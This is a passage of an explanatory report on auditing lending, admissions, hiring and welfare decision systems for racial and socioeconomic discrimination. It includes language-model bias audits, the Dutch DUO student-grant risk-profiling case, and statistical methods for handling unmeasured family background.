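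Whether an auditor should try to remove the class signal depends on the purpose of the audit. If an employer assumes that Black applicants are poor and rejects them for it, perceived class mediates the effect of race, and holding it constant hides part of the discrimination. Crabtree and colleagues leave the choice to the researcher. An auditor of socioeconomic background has to separate the signals of race and class, because otherwise they could mistake an effect of class for an effect of race.

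Adding cues to strengthen a signal can make it harder to tell what caused a change in the decision. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) gave five language models twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés. The versions differed in names, pronouns, descriptive phrases and a clause about affiliations. The clause for White candidates mentioned a university alumni network, which could signal class as well as race. Keita and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of race from the effect of these clauses when comparing the racial groups.

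### Language models and socioeconomic cues

Several recent audits have had language models make decisions while varying cues about neighbourhood, schooling or income. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) studied mortgages, *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2025) studied college admissions, and *Beyond Outcome Gaps* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied hiring.

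| Decision | Models | Material | Cues varied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mortgages | Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-Open-Finance-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B | 8,373 pairs from real applications, 267,936 queries | racial make-up of the neighbourhood, with its income matched |
| Admissions | Gemma 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral v0.3, Qwen 2 | 30,000 invented applicants, about 5 million queries | ZIP code, type of school, fee waiver, being the first in the family to attend college |
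| Hiring | GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, Qwen-3.5-flash | variants of real CVs, 311,494 records | university, city and hobbies, with identity cues varied separately |

For the mortgage audit, Agarwal and colleagues took applications that real lenders had refused, all from neighbourhoods with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations. They replaced the neighbourhood's figures with those of a mostly White one in the same metropolitan area whose relative income was within 10%. The largest gap was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7% of the original applications and 34.0% of the altered ones. Mistral-7B showed almost no gap in refusals, but when it refused both versions, it usually gave more reasons for refusing the one from the minority neighbourhood. Instructions to avoid bias, including one to ignore the neighbourhood, did not reliably narrow the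 gaps.

Because of the matching, neighbourhood income can explain little of these gaps, so this audit separates race from class better than most. The models may still have used a high minority share as a proxy for low family wealth, which the matching doesn't cover. Agarwal and colleagues didn't vary neighbourhood income by itself, so their results can't show how much a poor neighbourhood harms an application. Lenders had already refused all of these applications, and the gaps could differ for stronger ones.

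The admissions audit focused on class. Nghiem and colleagues gave each invented applicant a family income first, then generated matching test scores, grades, school type and other details, so that background affected many inputs together. They then estimated the effect of each cue among applicants with similar academic performance. Leaving aside Llama, which rejected nearly everyone, eligibility for a fee waiver multiplied the odds of admission by between 1.86 and 5.87 when the prompt didn't state the college's exact acceptance rate. This would raise a 10% chance of admission to between 17% and 39%. Being the first in the family to attend college also raised the odds.

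ZIP codes had a small effect in the opposite direction. Moving up one fifth in the ranking of ZIP codes by income raised the odds of admission by 3–8%. The models therefore favoured applicants whose forms stated a hardship, but not those whose address only implied one. Some of the ZIP code effect may reflect differences in academic performance, which Nghiem and colleagues adjusted for only in fifths. It could also reflect race, since the profiles used real ZIP codes and had no separate race cue.

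These estimates hold academic performance constant, so they leave out the effect of the lower test scores that come with a poor background. A model that gives poor applicants a bonus for a fee waiver could still admit fewer of them overall.

In the hiring audit, groups of language models acted as committees of recruiters and managers. Zhao and colleagues found that hiring rates for candidates from top-tier and lower-tier universities were within 1–2 percentage points of each other, even though the top-tier candidates scored 0.14–0.32 points higher. The difference in hiring may have been small because the committees were lenient. In a follow-up experiment, the committees hired 92.5% of candidates under the original instructions. If fewer jobs were available, the same gap in scores could exclude many more people.

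Zhao and colleagues varied universities, cities and hobbies separately from names and nationalities, so their design distinguishes class cues from race. However, an employer may see a well-known university as evidence of ability, so its effect isn't purely one of class. They also told the committees not to treat such cues as qualifications, but this changed the results less than their instructions on other kinds of bias did.

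*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes an audit in which Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 sociodemographic versions with the same symptoms. Across more than 1.7 million outputs, the models recommended advanced imaging significantly more often for patients labelled high-income than for those labelled low- or middle-income. These labels state income outright, but the triage audit that varied ZIP codes suggests that a model can also infer status from an address, so an auditor should test both kinds of cue.

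### Using a learned graph to choose test cases

An auditor can't try every possible application to a system with many inputs. One standard dataset with 19 inputs allows about 4 × 10¹⁵ combinations. Testing tools therefore search for pairs of applications that differ only in a protected attribute but get different predictions, usually by randomly altering the inputs that both applications share.

*Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (Du and Chen, 2025) uses a causal graph to guide that search. The method runs the discovery algorithm LiNGAM on the training data to find inputs that the protected attribute directly affects and that lie on a path to the label, then picks the one with the largest estimated causal effect. In data on law students, with race as the protected attribute, this was the law school admission test score. The search then starts from pairs of applications that can differ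 in both race and test score, and alters only the other inputs. At the end, the method searches the original data for a partner for each altered application, so that the final pairs differ only in race.

Du and Chen compared the method with six existing tools on eight datasets. It improved on them in 93% of 1,296 cases and found up to 420 more examples of discrimination. In 64% of cases it did better than a method that picks inputs by correlation alone, and in another 34% it did about equally well.

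The learned graphs aren't very believable. In the graph for the Adult census data, age affects gender through marital status. But the tool uses the graph only to choose where to search, then checks each pair on the system itself, so a wrong arrow wastes computing time without producing a false example. In the audits described earlier, a wrong arrow could change the conclusion.

The final pairs still differ in only one input, and it must be one the system uses. If a lender never asked about background, the tool has no background input to change. The auditor could tell the tool to treat postcode as the protected attribute, but would then be measuring the effect of postcode rather than background.

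## An audit in practice: the Dutch student grant checks

From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch student finance agency, DUO, scored students to help decide whose homes inspectors should visit. Students who live away from their parents get a larger grant, and DUO wanted to catch those who registered at another address while still living at home. The difference is about €2,000 a year, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection*, and in 2011 a minister put the annual cost of this misuse at tens of millions of euros.

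### How the score worked

The formula, which Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, print in full, was short:

Risk score = education factor × (points for age and distance + age adjustment)

The education factor was 1.2 for the two lower levels of vocational education, 1.1 for the two higher levels, 1.0 for higher professional education and 0.8 for university. Students under 19 registered in the same postcode as their parents got the most points for age and distance, 120, and students of 25 or over registered more than 50 km away got the fewest, 5. The adjustment added as many as 30 points for some older students who had left home young.

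DUO treated a score of 60 or more as high risk. A 23-year-old living 3 km from her parents got 55 points for age and distance. Her score rose to 66 if she was in a lower-level vocational course, which made her high risk, and fell to 44 if she was at university.

Staff then worked through regional lists, usually starting with the highest scores, and chose whom to visit. Their instructions, described in Algorithm Audit's *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* ("Preventing prejudice", 2024), included looking for students registered close to their parents or in crowded homes and leaving out student houses. The lists also showed each student's name. Private firms carried out most of the visits.

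The algorithm scored more than 350,000 students, but DUO checked a small fraction of them. Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection* reports 24,000 home visits between 2012 and 2022. The legal information service DataGuidance reports that DUO selected and checked about 21,500 students between 2013 and 2022.

### From a news story to an audit

In June 2023, a group of Dutch news organisations reported on students whom DUO had accused of misusing the grant. The organisations had asked 32 lawyers about their clients, and 367 of the 376 students had a migration background. This was a good reason to investigate, but the figures couldn't show how DUO selected students, because they covered only accused students who had found a lawyer.

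The education minister stopped the scoring, told DUO to select students at random, and hired the accounting firm PwC to investigate. DUO hired Algorithm Audit, a Dutch foundation that tests algorithms for bias. The Dutch data protection authority opened its own investigation.

DUO didn't record students' migration background, so none of the investigators could look it up in its files. PwC used migration statistics for postcodes and concluded only that it could not be certain DUO had treated like cases alike. Algorithm Audit had considered the same statistics and rejected them because they describe all residents of a postcode, and students differ from their neighbours in housing and socioeconomic status. If 40% of residents have a migration background, the share among the students DUO visited there could be much higher or lower.

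Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, provided a better source in May 2024. DUO sent it students' citizen numbers, education, age, distance from their parents and outcomes in the checks. The office matched these records to countries of birth and returned only group totals, rounded to the nearest ten. One total might be the number of university students aged 19–20, living 2–5 km from their parents, who had a non-European background. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) analyses totals for 1,401 such groups, so the auditors never saw any individual's origin.

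The totals cover every recipient of the grant on a given date, so sampling error isn't a problem. But the auditors could compare only the groups they had requested totals for. They could compare selection rates among students in the same risk category, but not among students with the same education, age and distance. They also had no totals by family income.

### Selection at each stage

In this audit, a student has a non-European background if they or a parent were born outside Europe. The rates below are calculated from the totals for 2014, when the grant still covered all types of education.

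| Stage | Students | Non-European background | Everyone else | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Received the grant | 248,650 | 54,700 people | 193,950 people | |
| High-risk score | 42,800 | 28% | 14% | 2.0 |
| Selected by staff | 3,180 | 3.7% | 0.6% | 6.2 |
| Visited | 2,810 | 3.3% | 0.5% | 6.2 |
| Visited, no misuse found | 1,570 | 1.3% | 0.4% | 3.0 |
| Misuse found | 1,240 | 2.0% | 0.09% | 22 |

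(The addendum also gives 2,810 as the number selected, but its figures for each risk category add up to 3,180. The difference is probably visits that inspectors could not complete.)

The score doubled the chance of a high-risk label for students with a non-European background, and manual selection widened the gap. Even among students with high-risk scores, staff selected those with a non-European background 5.5 times as often as those of Dutch origin. The score may still account for some of this difference, because "high risk" covered everything from 60 to 180 points and staff usually started with the highest scores. Algorithm Audit found no sign of prejudice among individual officials, but explaining the gap was outside the scope of its research.

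The results for 2019 are less uniform. Students with a non-European background were 0.9 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to have a high-risk score, even though staff selected them 3.6 times as often. Many had parents with no known address, and the formula gave these students a score of zero.

### Looking for bias without data on origin

Holstege and colleagues also tested whether an auditor could have found the problem without the statistics office. They used an unsupervised bias detection tool, which searches for groups that a system treats differently and needs no data on ethnicity or other protected attributes.

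The tool starts with all students in one cluster. It then repeatedly picks the cluster in which high-risk labels vary most and splits it in two, grouping students with similar education, age and distance. It keeps a split if both parts are large enough and at least one has a share of high-risk students at least as high as the original cluster's. Holstege and colleagues formed the clusters with 80% of the data and tested the differences on the other 20%, because a search for differences will find some by chance.

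For 2014, leaving out students with unknown risk, the tool found three clusters:

| Typical students | Number | High risk | Estimated share with non-European background |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| University, far from parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| Higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| Vocational education, near parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

The last column comes from the statistics office's totals, which Holstege and colleagues used only after the tool had formed the clusters. Without those totals, an auditor would have learned only that vocational students living near their parents got high scores, which is already clear from the formula. The tool would be more useful for a system whose formula the auditor can't see. The tool can't show whether a cluster differs in migration background, family income or both. Holstege and colleagues present the tool as a starting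 point for human experts, not a test for discrimination.

### The likely graph

Family circumstances (S) and migration background (A) probably both affect which type of education a student enters and how far from home they live. Dutch schools sort children into tracks at about 12, partly on a teacher's assessment, and a student whose family can't help with rent may move in with an aunt nearby. Education and distance then raise the score, and the score raises the chance of a visit:

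S and A → education and distance → score → visit

The auditors had much better evidence for the later arrows than for the earlier ones.

| Link | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
| Education, age and distance → score | the formula |
| Score → visit | DUO's procedure for working through the lists |
| Distance → visit, apart from the score | staff instructions and selection rates |
| Migration background – education and distance | strong associations in the group totals |
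| Family circumstances → education and distance | none in the audit |
| Education → misuse | inconsistent results from two random samples |
| Distance → misuse | an association at some distances |

In 2014, 63.3% of students in lower-level vocational courses had a non-European background, compared with 13.2% at university. Students living within a kilometre of their parents were also far more likely to have a non-European background than those living more than 50 km away. Age had the opposite effect on scores, since students with a non-European background were older on average and older students got fewer points. These associations explain how the formula produced unequal scores, but not why the groups differed in education and distance from their parents.

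For example, suppose 35% of students from poor families and 7% of others had high-risk scores, whatever their origin. If 75% of students with a non-European background and 25% of everyone else came from poor families, the rates would be 28% and 14%, just as in the table. The same rates could also arise if family income had no effect and migration background affected education and distance in other ways. The group totals fit both cases, so we can't tell from this audit how much of the disparity ran through family income.

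DUO probably had data that an auditor could have used as a rough measure of S. It paid an additional grant to students whose parents had low incomes, and the staff's lists showed which forms of student finance each person received. The auditor could have compared scores separately for students with and without this grant. Statistics Netherlands could then have broken down its totals by additional grant as well as by origin.

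Amnesty International argues that DUO discriminated by socioeconomic status anyway, because the formula penalised vocational students. People with a qualification from the upper three vocational levels earned €48,200 on average in 2023, compared with €66,500 for graduates of higher professional education and universities. Amnesty treats a student's own education as part of their status, and on this definition the formula alone is enough to show unequal treatment. The argument doesn't establish how students from poor families fared, since some of them go to university and some vocational students have rich parents.

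### Did the inputs predict misuse?

DUO's staff chose the criteria from experience and common sense in 2010, then set the weights using data on 934 students. There is no record of how they chose those students. If the staff had picked students they already suspected, the weights would partly reflect their suspicions.

DUO found misuse by 38.9% of the students it selected in 2014, compared with 3.6% in a random sample. The first figure reflects the staff's choices as well as the score, so it doesn't justify the education factor or any other single criterion.

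The random samples, of 387 students in 2014 and 293 in 2017, are better evidence because DUO's suspicions did not affect who was selected. Algorithm Audit found no significant differences in misuse by age. It found significant differences by education in 2014 but not in 2017, and considered this too inconsistent to justify the education criterion. Several distance categories were significantly related to misuse.

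Misuse rates were below 4%, so the samples contained only about 14 and 11 cases, too few to reliably detect a real difference. An auditor would need about 1,500 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 3% and 5%. The samples were also too small to show whether students with a non-European background misused the grant more often than others.

The association between distance and misuse has several possible explanations. Distance might affect misuse, because living near home could make it easier to move back without telling DUO. Family circumstances might affect both distance and misuse. Misuse might also affect distance, because a student who secretly lives at home needs a false address, and the easiest one to borrow may belong to a relative nearby. Distance would then be a useful sign of misuse without causing it, but selecting students by distance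 would still send inspectors to honest students who live near their parents because they have little money.

Excessive checking cannot fully explain the large number of findings against students with a non-European background, though Algorithm Audit attributes the number mostly to it. In its figures, about 60% of visits to these students led to a finding of misuse, compared with 17% of visits to other students, and extra visits alone would not raise the rate per visit. One reason for the difference may be that 41% of the other students whom staff selected had low risk scores, compared with 8% of those with a non-European background. Misuse may also have been more common among the students with a non-European background whom staff selected, or DUO may have accepted weaker evidence against them.

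DUO's findings of misuse could be wrong. From December 2011, the law required DUO only to make it plausible that a student did not live at the registered address. Amnesty International interviewed a vocational student, whom it calls Maureen, who lived with her grandmother. Inspectors visited days before she left for an internship in Curaçao and found few of her belongings, because she had packed them and taken them to her mother's house. DUO reclaimed €3,500 from her. Nobody has evaluated how inspectors conducted their visits, so DUO's findings are an uncertain label for actual misuse.

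### Apology and compensation

The government apologised for indirect discrimination in March 2024, after the first reports from PwC and Algorithm Audit. In November, the data protection authority concluded that the algorithm was discriminatory and, according to DataGuidance, that the criteria had no objective justification.

On 29 October 2024, a court ruled that evidence from a discriminatory check was invalid. Algorithm Audit's *Bias analysis indirect discrimination in control process Dutch Executive Agency for Education* records that on 11 November the minister announced €61 million in compensation for more than 10,000 students. DUO was to reverse every decision since 2012 that relied on the risk profile, so students would not have to prove that they had lived at their registered address.

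The apology covered students with a migration background but did not acknowledge discrimination by socioeconomic status. Amnesty International wants the government to acknowledge this discrimination and to make socioeconomic status a protected characteristic in Dutch law. The minister also announced plans for a new risk-based system. Algorithm Audit recommends testing a profile's criteria on a larger random sample before DUO uses a profile again. It also advises against using the same criterion in both the score and the manual selection.

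## When background is measured poorly or not at all

The Dutch auditors had the complete formula but no record of family income, and most auditors are in a similar position. We can see how this affects an audit by deleting the column for socioeconomic background (S) from the first lender's 1,000 applications.

### Two explanations of the same records

The remaining records contain only postcodes and repayments. Of the 500 applicants in the flagged district, 26% defaulted, and of the 500 elsewhere, 14% did. At least two explanations fit these figures:

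| | Postcode only stands in for background | The district itself causes defaults |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Default rate in the district | 26% | 26% |
| Default rate elsewhere | 14% | 14% |
| Default rate if everyone lived in the district | 20% | 26% |
| Default rate if nobody did | 20% | 14% |
| Effect of living in the district | 0 points | 12 points |

The lender can observe only the top two rows, which are the same under both explanations. With a million applications, the auditor would know the 26% and the 14% almost exactly but still could not choose between the columns. The effect of the district is therefore unidentifiable, meaning that several values fit the same data. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) uses the term in this sense.

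### Bounds that need no assumptions

The records do rule out some effects. To calculate the effect of the district, the auditor needs the share of all 1,000 applicants who would default if everyone lived there. Half of them already do, and their 130 defaults are 13% of the total. Nobody knows how the other half would have fared in the district. If none of them would have defaulted, the total is 13%, and if all of them would have, it is 63%. The same reasoning applies if nobody lived in the district, starting from the 70 defaults elsewhere:

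0.13 ≤ P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) ≤ 0.63

0.07 ≤ P(Y=1 | do(X=0)) ≤ 0.57

The effect is the difference between these two quantities, so it lies between 0.13 − 0.57 = −0.44 and 0.63 − 0.07 = +0.56.

With a yes-or-no input and outcome, this range is always exactly 1 wide and always includes zero. The upper end is the share of people who either live in the district and default or live elsewhere and repay (0.13 + 0.43). The lower end is minus the share of everyone else (0.37 + 0.07). So without assumptions, the auditor can't tell whether the district raises or lowers risk.

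The ends of the range are implausible. For the effect to be +0.56, every applicant from elsewhere would have to default if they lived in the district, and every applicant in the district would have to repay if they lived elsewhere. Mild assumptions exclude such cases. If living in the district never makes anyone less likely to default, the lower end rises to 0. Suppose also that background is the only confounder, and that people from poor backgrounds are more likely to live in the district and more likely to default wherever they live. The raw gap can then only overstate the effect, so the upper end falls to 0.12. A range of 0 to 0.12 is still consistent with both explanations in the table.

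To narrow the range further, the auditor would have to assume a limit on how strongly unrecorded background acts or how many people it affects. In *A General Approach for Assessing Sensitivity to Violations of Causal Assumptions*, Duarte (2026) calculates how the bounds widen as an assumption fails for more of the population.

Rho and colleagues calculated bounds on spurious effects in the COMPAS risk score that allow for hidden common causes. They prove that any hidden cause can be replaced by one with a limited number of values without changing the data or the effect. For four yes-or-no variables, 17 values are enough. The spurious effect of being over 30 on the chance of a high score was between −26 and +32 percentage points, which is too wide a range to support any conclusion. For race, it was between 23 and 28 points, close to the raw gap of 25. That range is narrow because the graph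 had no causal path from race to the score, so the whole gap had to be spurious. Adding an arrow from race to prior offences would probably have made the range much wider.

### What the auditor can still find out

| Question about the first lender | Answer without any record of S |
| --- | --- |
| How does the decision use postcode? | known from the code or from queries |
| How well does postcode predict default? | known from the records of past loans |
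| How much does the district affect default? | between −44 and +56 points |
| What share of poor applicants does the lender refuse? | unknown |
| Why does postcode predict default? | unknown |

Records from before a decision system existed can help when some risk factors are unrecorded but group membership is known. In *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, Byun, Sam and colleagues (2024) consider a new medical treatment that doctors allocate partly on facts nobody wrote down. Records from before the treatment existed give unbiased estimates of patients' risk, because no allocation decision had yet affected the outcomes. Byun, Sam and colleagues use these estimates to bound the share of high-risk patients in each group who later got the treatment. A lender that once approved everyone would have similar records, but it would still need data on S to compare poor applicants with others.

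### Combining two datasets

Sometimes one file contains decisions and postcodes, another contains postcodes and backgrounds, and nobody can match the people in them. Suppose a survey of the lender's applicants finds that 80% of those in the district and 20% of those elsewhere grew up poor. The first lender refuses everyone in the district and nobody else, so the auditor can calculate its refusal rates exactly. It refuses 400 of the 500 poor applicants and 100 of the 500 others. (A survey of all residents might give the wrong shares, which is why the Dutch auditors asked for group totals covering students.)

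Exact answers like this are rare. Kallus and colleagues prove that the gap between groups cannot be identified unless the variables that appear in both files perfectly predict either the decision or group membership. Suppose the lender also uses credit history and refuses 300 of the 500 applicants in the district and 100 of the 500 elsewhere.

| | Poor applicants | Refusals | Fewest poor applicants refused | Most poor applicants refused |
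| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In the district | 400 | 300 | 200 | 300 |
| Elsewhere | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Total | 500 | 400 | 200 (40%) | 400 (80%) |

At least 200 of the applicants refused in the district must be poor, because only 100 others applied there. If the lender refused as few poor applicants as possible, it also refused 40% of the others, and there is no gap between the two groups' refusal rates. If it refused as many poor applicants as possible, it refused none of the others, and the gap is 80 percentage points.

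Analysts often avoid such a wide range by assuming that, within each area, refusals are unrelated to background. This assumption gives refusal rates of 52% and 28%, a gap of 24 points. Kallus and colleagues consider it unrealistic in most cases, because one or two shared variables seldom capture everything that links group membership to decisions. It would fail here if poor applicants had worse credit records than their neighbours.

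They tested the bounds on 14,903 US mortgage applications. The applicants had reported their race, so the true racial gaps in approval were known. With county, income or both as the shared variables, the bounds always contained the true gap but were fairly wide and never excluded zero. Using income as well as county narrowed them very little. In a second test, on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, genetic data predicted race well enough to give narrow bounds. A loan form is unlikely to contain anything that predicts childhood poverty that well.

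### A marker that is right for 80% of people

Suppose the auditor has a deprivation marker, M, for each applicant. It correctly classifies 80% of people from poor backgrounds and 80% of the others. Among people of the same background, its errors are unrelated to where they live and whether they default. Statisticians call this non-differential error.

| | Marked poor (M=1) | Marked other (M=0) |
| --- | --- | --- |
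| In the district | 340 people, 98 defaults (28.8%) | 160 people, 32 defaults (20%) |
| Elsewhere | 160 people, 32 defaults (20%) | 340 people, 38 defaults (11.2%) |

The district appears to add 8.8 points to the risk in both columns, so adjusting for M gives an effect of 8.8 points, although the true effect is zero. The adjustment removes only about a quarter of the spurious 12 points because people with the same marker don't have the same mix of backgrounds. Among those marked poor, 94% of the district's residents grew up poor, compared with 50% of people elsewhere. Even a marker that was right for 95% of people would leave 3.2 points of spurious effect.

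An auditor who used this marker in a coefficient-shift test would report that background explains 26% of the district's weight, when it actually explains all of it. The small shifts the FTC found for car insurance may be too low for the same reason.

A poor marker of background can still put a useful limit on the true effect. *A general condition for bias attenuation by a nondifferentially mismeasured confounder* (Zhang and Lee, 2024) proves that under certain conditions the adjusted figure lies between the raw gap and the true effect. Background must push both the input and the outcome consistently in one direction, the marker's errors must be non-differential, and the marker must tend to rise with true background. Income recorded only in brackets meets the last condition, as does income with random noise of the kind the US Census Bureau added to its 2020 figures to protect privacy. For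 the lender, the auditor could conclude that the district adds at most 8.8 points.

When background and its marker are both binary, the auditor can partly check whether background affects risk in the same direction in the district and elsewhere. *On the Monotonicity of a Nondifferentially Mismeasured Binary Confounder* (Peña, 2020) shows that if the outcome consistently rises with the marker, it also rises with the true confounder. If a poor background instead raised risk in the district and lowered it elsewhere, adjusting for the marker could make the estimate worse.

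An auditor who knows the marker's error rate can correct for its errors. If p is the number of people in the district who grew up poor, the marker should label 0.8p + 0.2(500 − p) of them as poor. Setting this equal to 340 gives p = 400. The same calculation for the 130 defaulters gives 120 who grew up poor, so the default rate among poor residents is 120/400, or 30%. Finding the error rate is harder because the lender's file doesn't contain it. The auditor could estimate it by asking a sample of applicants about their parents' jobs.

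### Area averages

An area average, such as a deprivation index, is also an imperfect marker of background because it gives everyone in a neighbourhood the same value. Binkytė and colleagues call the resulting error measurement bias, and give the example of a hiring audit that uses postcode in place of socioeconomic status.

In the lender's case, the flagged district is a marker of poverty that is right for 80% of applicants, since 400 poor applicants live inside it and 400 applicants who aren't poor live outside it. But its errors depend entirely on X. If the auditor used the district as the measure of background, every resident would count as poor and nobody elsewhere would. The auditor couldn't adjust for background, because there would be no one outside the district with the same marker to compare residents with.

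Scores for smaller areas would allow some comparisons within the district, but their errors would still depend on the address. A deprivation score for the place where the applicant grew up would probably be better, because its errors depend less on where the applicant lives now.

### Race guessed from names and addresses

The best evidence on errors that depend on an address comes from audits of race. Except on mortgages, US lenders generally may not ask applicants their race, so regulators have relied on guesses. One common method, Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding, multiplies three figures for each racial group: the share of people with the applicant's surname who belong to the group, the share of the group with the applicant's first name, and the share of the group living in the applicant's area. The analyst then picks the group with the highest result. The method assumes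 that names and addresses are unrelated among people of the same race. This assumption fails when relatives live near each other.

Colorado's 2023 draft rule for life insurers specified this method, and New York's circular letter also allows insurers to infer race. In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) tested the method on 1,851,858 North Carolina voters with driving licences, who had stated their race when they registered. The researchers assigned each voter the average monthly car insurance premium for their ZIP code, age and gender, assuming a clean record and good credit.

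Of the people the method labelled Black, 73.9% were Black. It labelled about a third of all Black voters as White. The table gives the gap in monthly premiums between each group and White voters, before any controls:

| Group | Reported race | Mixing alone | Guessed race |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asian | $2.04 | $1.68 | $1.77 |
| Black | $2.66 | $1.71 | $3.42 |
| Hispanic | $3.55 | $2.52 | $3.32 |

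The "mixing alone" calculation isolates the effect of putting people in the wrong group. Xin and colleagues replaced each person's premium with the average for their reported race, then regressed these averages on guessed race. The people labelled Black include 82,036 White voters, which lowers the group's average from $2.66 to $2.08 above the average for people who reported being White. The people labelled White include many Black voters, which raises that group's average by $0.37. The gap between the two labelled groups is therefore $1.71.

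With actual premiums, however, guessed race gave a gap of $3.42 for Black voters, 29% more than the true figure. The errors varied with the racial make-up of ZIP codes, and were still associated with premiums after the researchers adjusted for that make-up and local income, poverty and unemployment. The method probably overstates the gap because it tends to label people as members of the locally dominant group. It often misses Black voters in mostly White areas, so the group it labels Black is concentrated in mostly Black areas, where premiums are higher.

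Even with controls for age, gender and the ZIP code's income, poverty and unemployment, the gap for Black voters was larger using guessed race ($2.27) than using reported race ($1.74). For Asian voters, the gap was $1.18 with either measure.

The overestimate may be smaller in a real insurer's data. Premiums in this study vary only with ZIP code, age and gender, and the guess also uses ZIP code, so its errors are more closely linked to prices than usual. Earlier mortgage studies that Xin and colleagues review found both overestimates and underestimates, so an auditor can't apply a standard correction.

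Guessing background from a surname and address would probably be even less reliable than guessing ethnicity, since a surname is a weaker clue to childhood poverty. Xin and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party could hold the sensitive data and run the comparison. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (Kilbertus, 2021) develops cryptographic protocols that let an outside body check a model against encrypted personal data, so that people don't have to disclose their data and the organisation doesn't have to disclose its model. Either approach could work for data on parents' jobs or free school meals.

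### Negative controls

An auditor with no measure of background can still test for confounding using a negative control outcome. *Regression-Based Proximal Causal Inference* (2024) defines this as an outcome that the input is known not to affect but that is associated with the hidden confounder. For the lender, it might be whether applicants fell behind on a phone bill before they moved to their current address.

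Suppose 40% of applicants from poor backgrounds had old arrears, compared with 20% of the others. The rates are then 36% among people who now live in the district and 24% among people elsewhere. Living in the district can't have caused arrears that came before the move, so residents must already have differed from other people when they arrived. This test needs no record of S, but it assumes that old arrears didn't affect where people could live. If landlords elsewhere had turned away applicants with unpaid bills, the arrears would have helped cause the move, and the gap could exist without any difference in background.

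Removing confounding with the control requires stronger assumptions than detecting it. Subtracting the control's gap from the gap in defaults gives 12 − 12 = 0 here, which is the right answer only because a poor background adds 20 points to both outcomes. If it added 10 points to phone arrears, the control's gap would be 6 points, and the auditor would wrongly attribute the remaining 6 points to the district.

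Auditors can also use a negative control exposure, which is an input that can't affect the outcome but shares its hidden causes. A sibling's postcode might qualify, if the sibling's circumstances don't affect the applicant's ability to repay. *Negative control exposure studies in the presence of measurement error* describes simulations in which analysts subtract the control's association with the outcome from the main exposure's. Neither variable affected the outcome, but a hidden confounder gave each an association of 0.14. With perfect measurement, subtraction correctly gave zero. It gave 0.046 when 10% of the control's values were wrong, and −0.047 when 10% of the main exposure's values were wrong instead. When half of the control's values were wrong, subtraction removed none of the confounding. A lender probably has accurate postcodes for its applicants and much less accurate ones for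 their siblings, so some of the confounding would remain.

### Two imperfect measures of background

An auditor can use two poor measures of background to identify an effect that one alone would not identify. Suppose the auditor has a second marker, N, which is also right for 80% of people. M could be the deprivation score of the neighbourhood where an applicant grew up, and N could be a record of free school meals. Miao, Geng and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2016), in *Identifying Causal Effects With Proxy Variables of an Unmeasured Confounder*, prove that an auditor can identify the effect of X from such a pair without knowing how accurate either marker is.

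The auditor still averages the default rates of people with M=1 and M=0, but uses N to choose the weights:

P(Y=1 | do(x)) = q P(Y=1 | M=1, x) + (1 − q) P(Y=1 | M=0, x)

q = [P(N=1) − P(N=1 | M=0, x)] / [P(N=1 | M=1, x) − P(N=1 | M=0, x)]

The weight q makes the share of people with N=1 the same in the weighted group as among all applicants. Since N depends only on background, the share of people who grew up poor then also matches.

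In the district, N marks 76.5% of people with M=1 as poor and 50% of people with M=0. It marks 50% of all applicants, so q is 0 and the estimate is the 20% default rate of residents with M=0, half of whom grew up poor. Elsewhere, N marks 50% of people with M=1 and 23.5% of people with M=0, so q is 1 and the estimate is again 20%. The estimated effect of the district is therefore zero, which is correct. Ordinary adjustment for M gives 8.8 points because it uses a weight of 0.5 in both places.

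The method works only if the errors in the two markers are unrelated. If N were a copy of M, q would be 0.5 everywhere and the 8.8 points would return. If N copied M for one applicant in five and had independent errors for the rest, 4.3 points would remain. Two scores calculated from the same address would therefore be a bad pair. M must also have no link to default except through background and the district, and N must have no link to M or the district except through background. The auditor can't fully check these conditions without S. The formula also requires M and N to be associated both inside and outside the district, which the auditor can check.

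Each marker also needs at least as many categories as the hidden confounder. Two yes-or-no markers are enough in the lender's example because S has only two values. Real backgrounds differ in income, wealth, education and much else, so an actual audit would need more detailed measures. *Bias Formulas for Violations of Proximal Identification Assumptions* (2022) recommends recording many characteristics at the outset.

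Choosing a pair takes the same kind of judgement as drawing a graph. According to *Semiparametric proximal causal inference* (2020), the analyst has to sort the recorded variables correctly into common causes, input-side markers and outcome-side markers. *A regression-based approach for bidirectional proximal causal inference* (2025) describes a study where unrecorded socioeconomic confounding was a concern. The study used the generosity of a US welfare programme as the input-side control and the prison population as the outcome-side control. Welfare payments might affect the outcome directly, which would rule them out as a control.

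With only one marker, an auditor can sometimes still test whether the input has any effect. Miao and colleagues show that this requires an input with more categories than the hidden confounder, so if background has two values, the lender needs at least three areas. If postcode has no effect, an area's default rate depends only on its share of poor residents, and so does the share that M marks as poor. Plotting one rate against the other should then put all the areas on a straight line. In the flagged district, the marker labels 68% of people as poor and 26% of residents default. Elsewhere, the figures are 32% and 14%. A third area where the marker labels 50% as poor should therefore have a default rate of 20%. If the rate there were 27% among many thousands of applicants, the auditor could reject the explanation that postcode only stands in for a two-valued background, although the cause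 could still be a part of background that two values don't capture.

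## How strong would unobserved background have to be?

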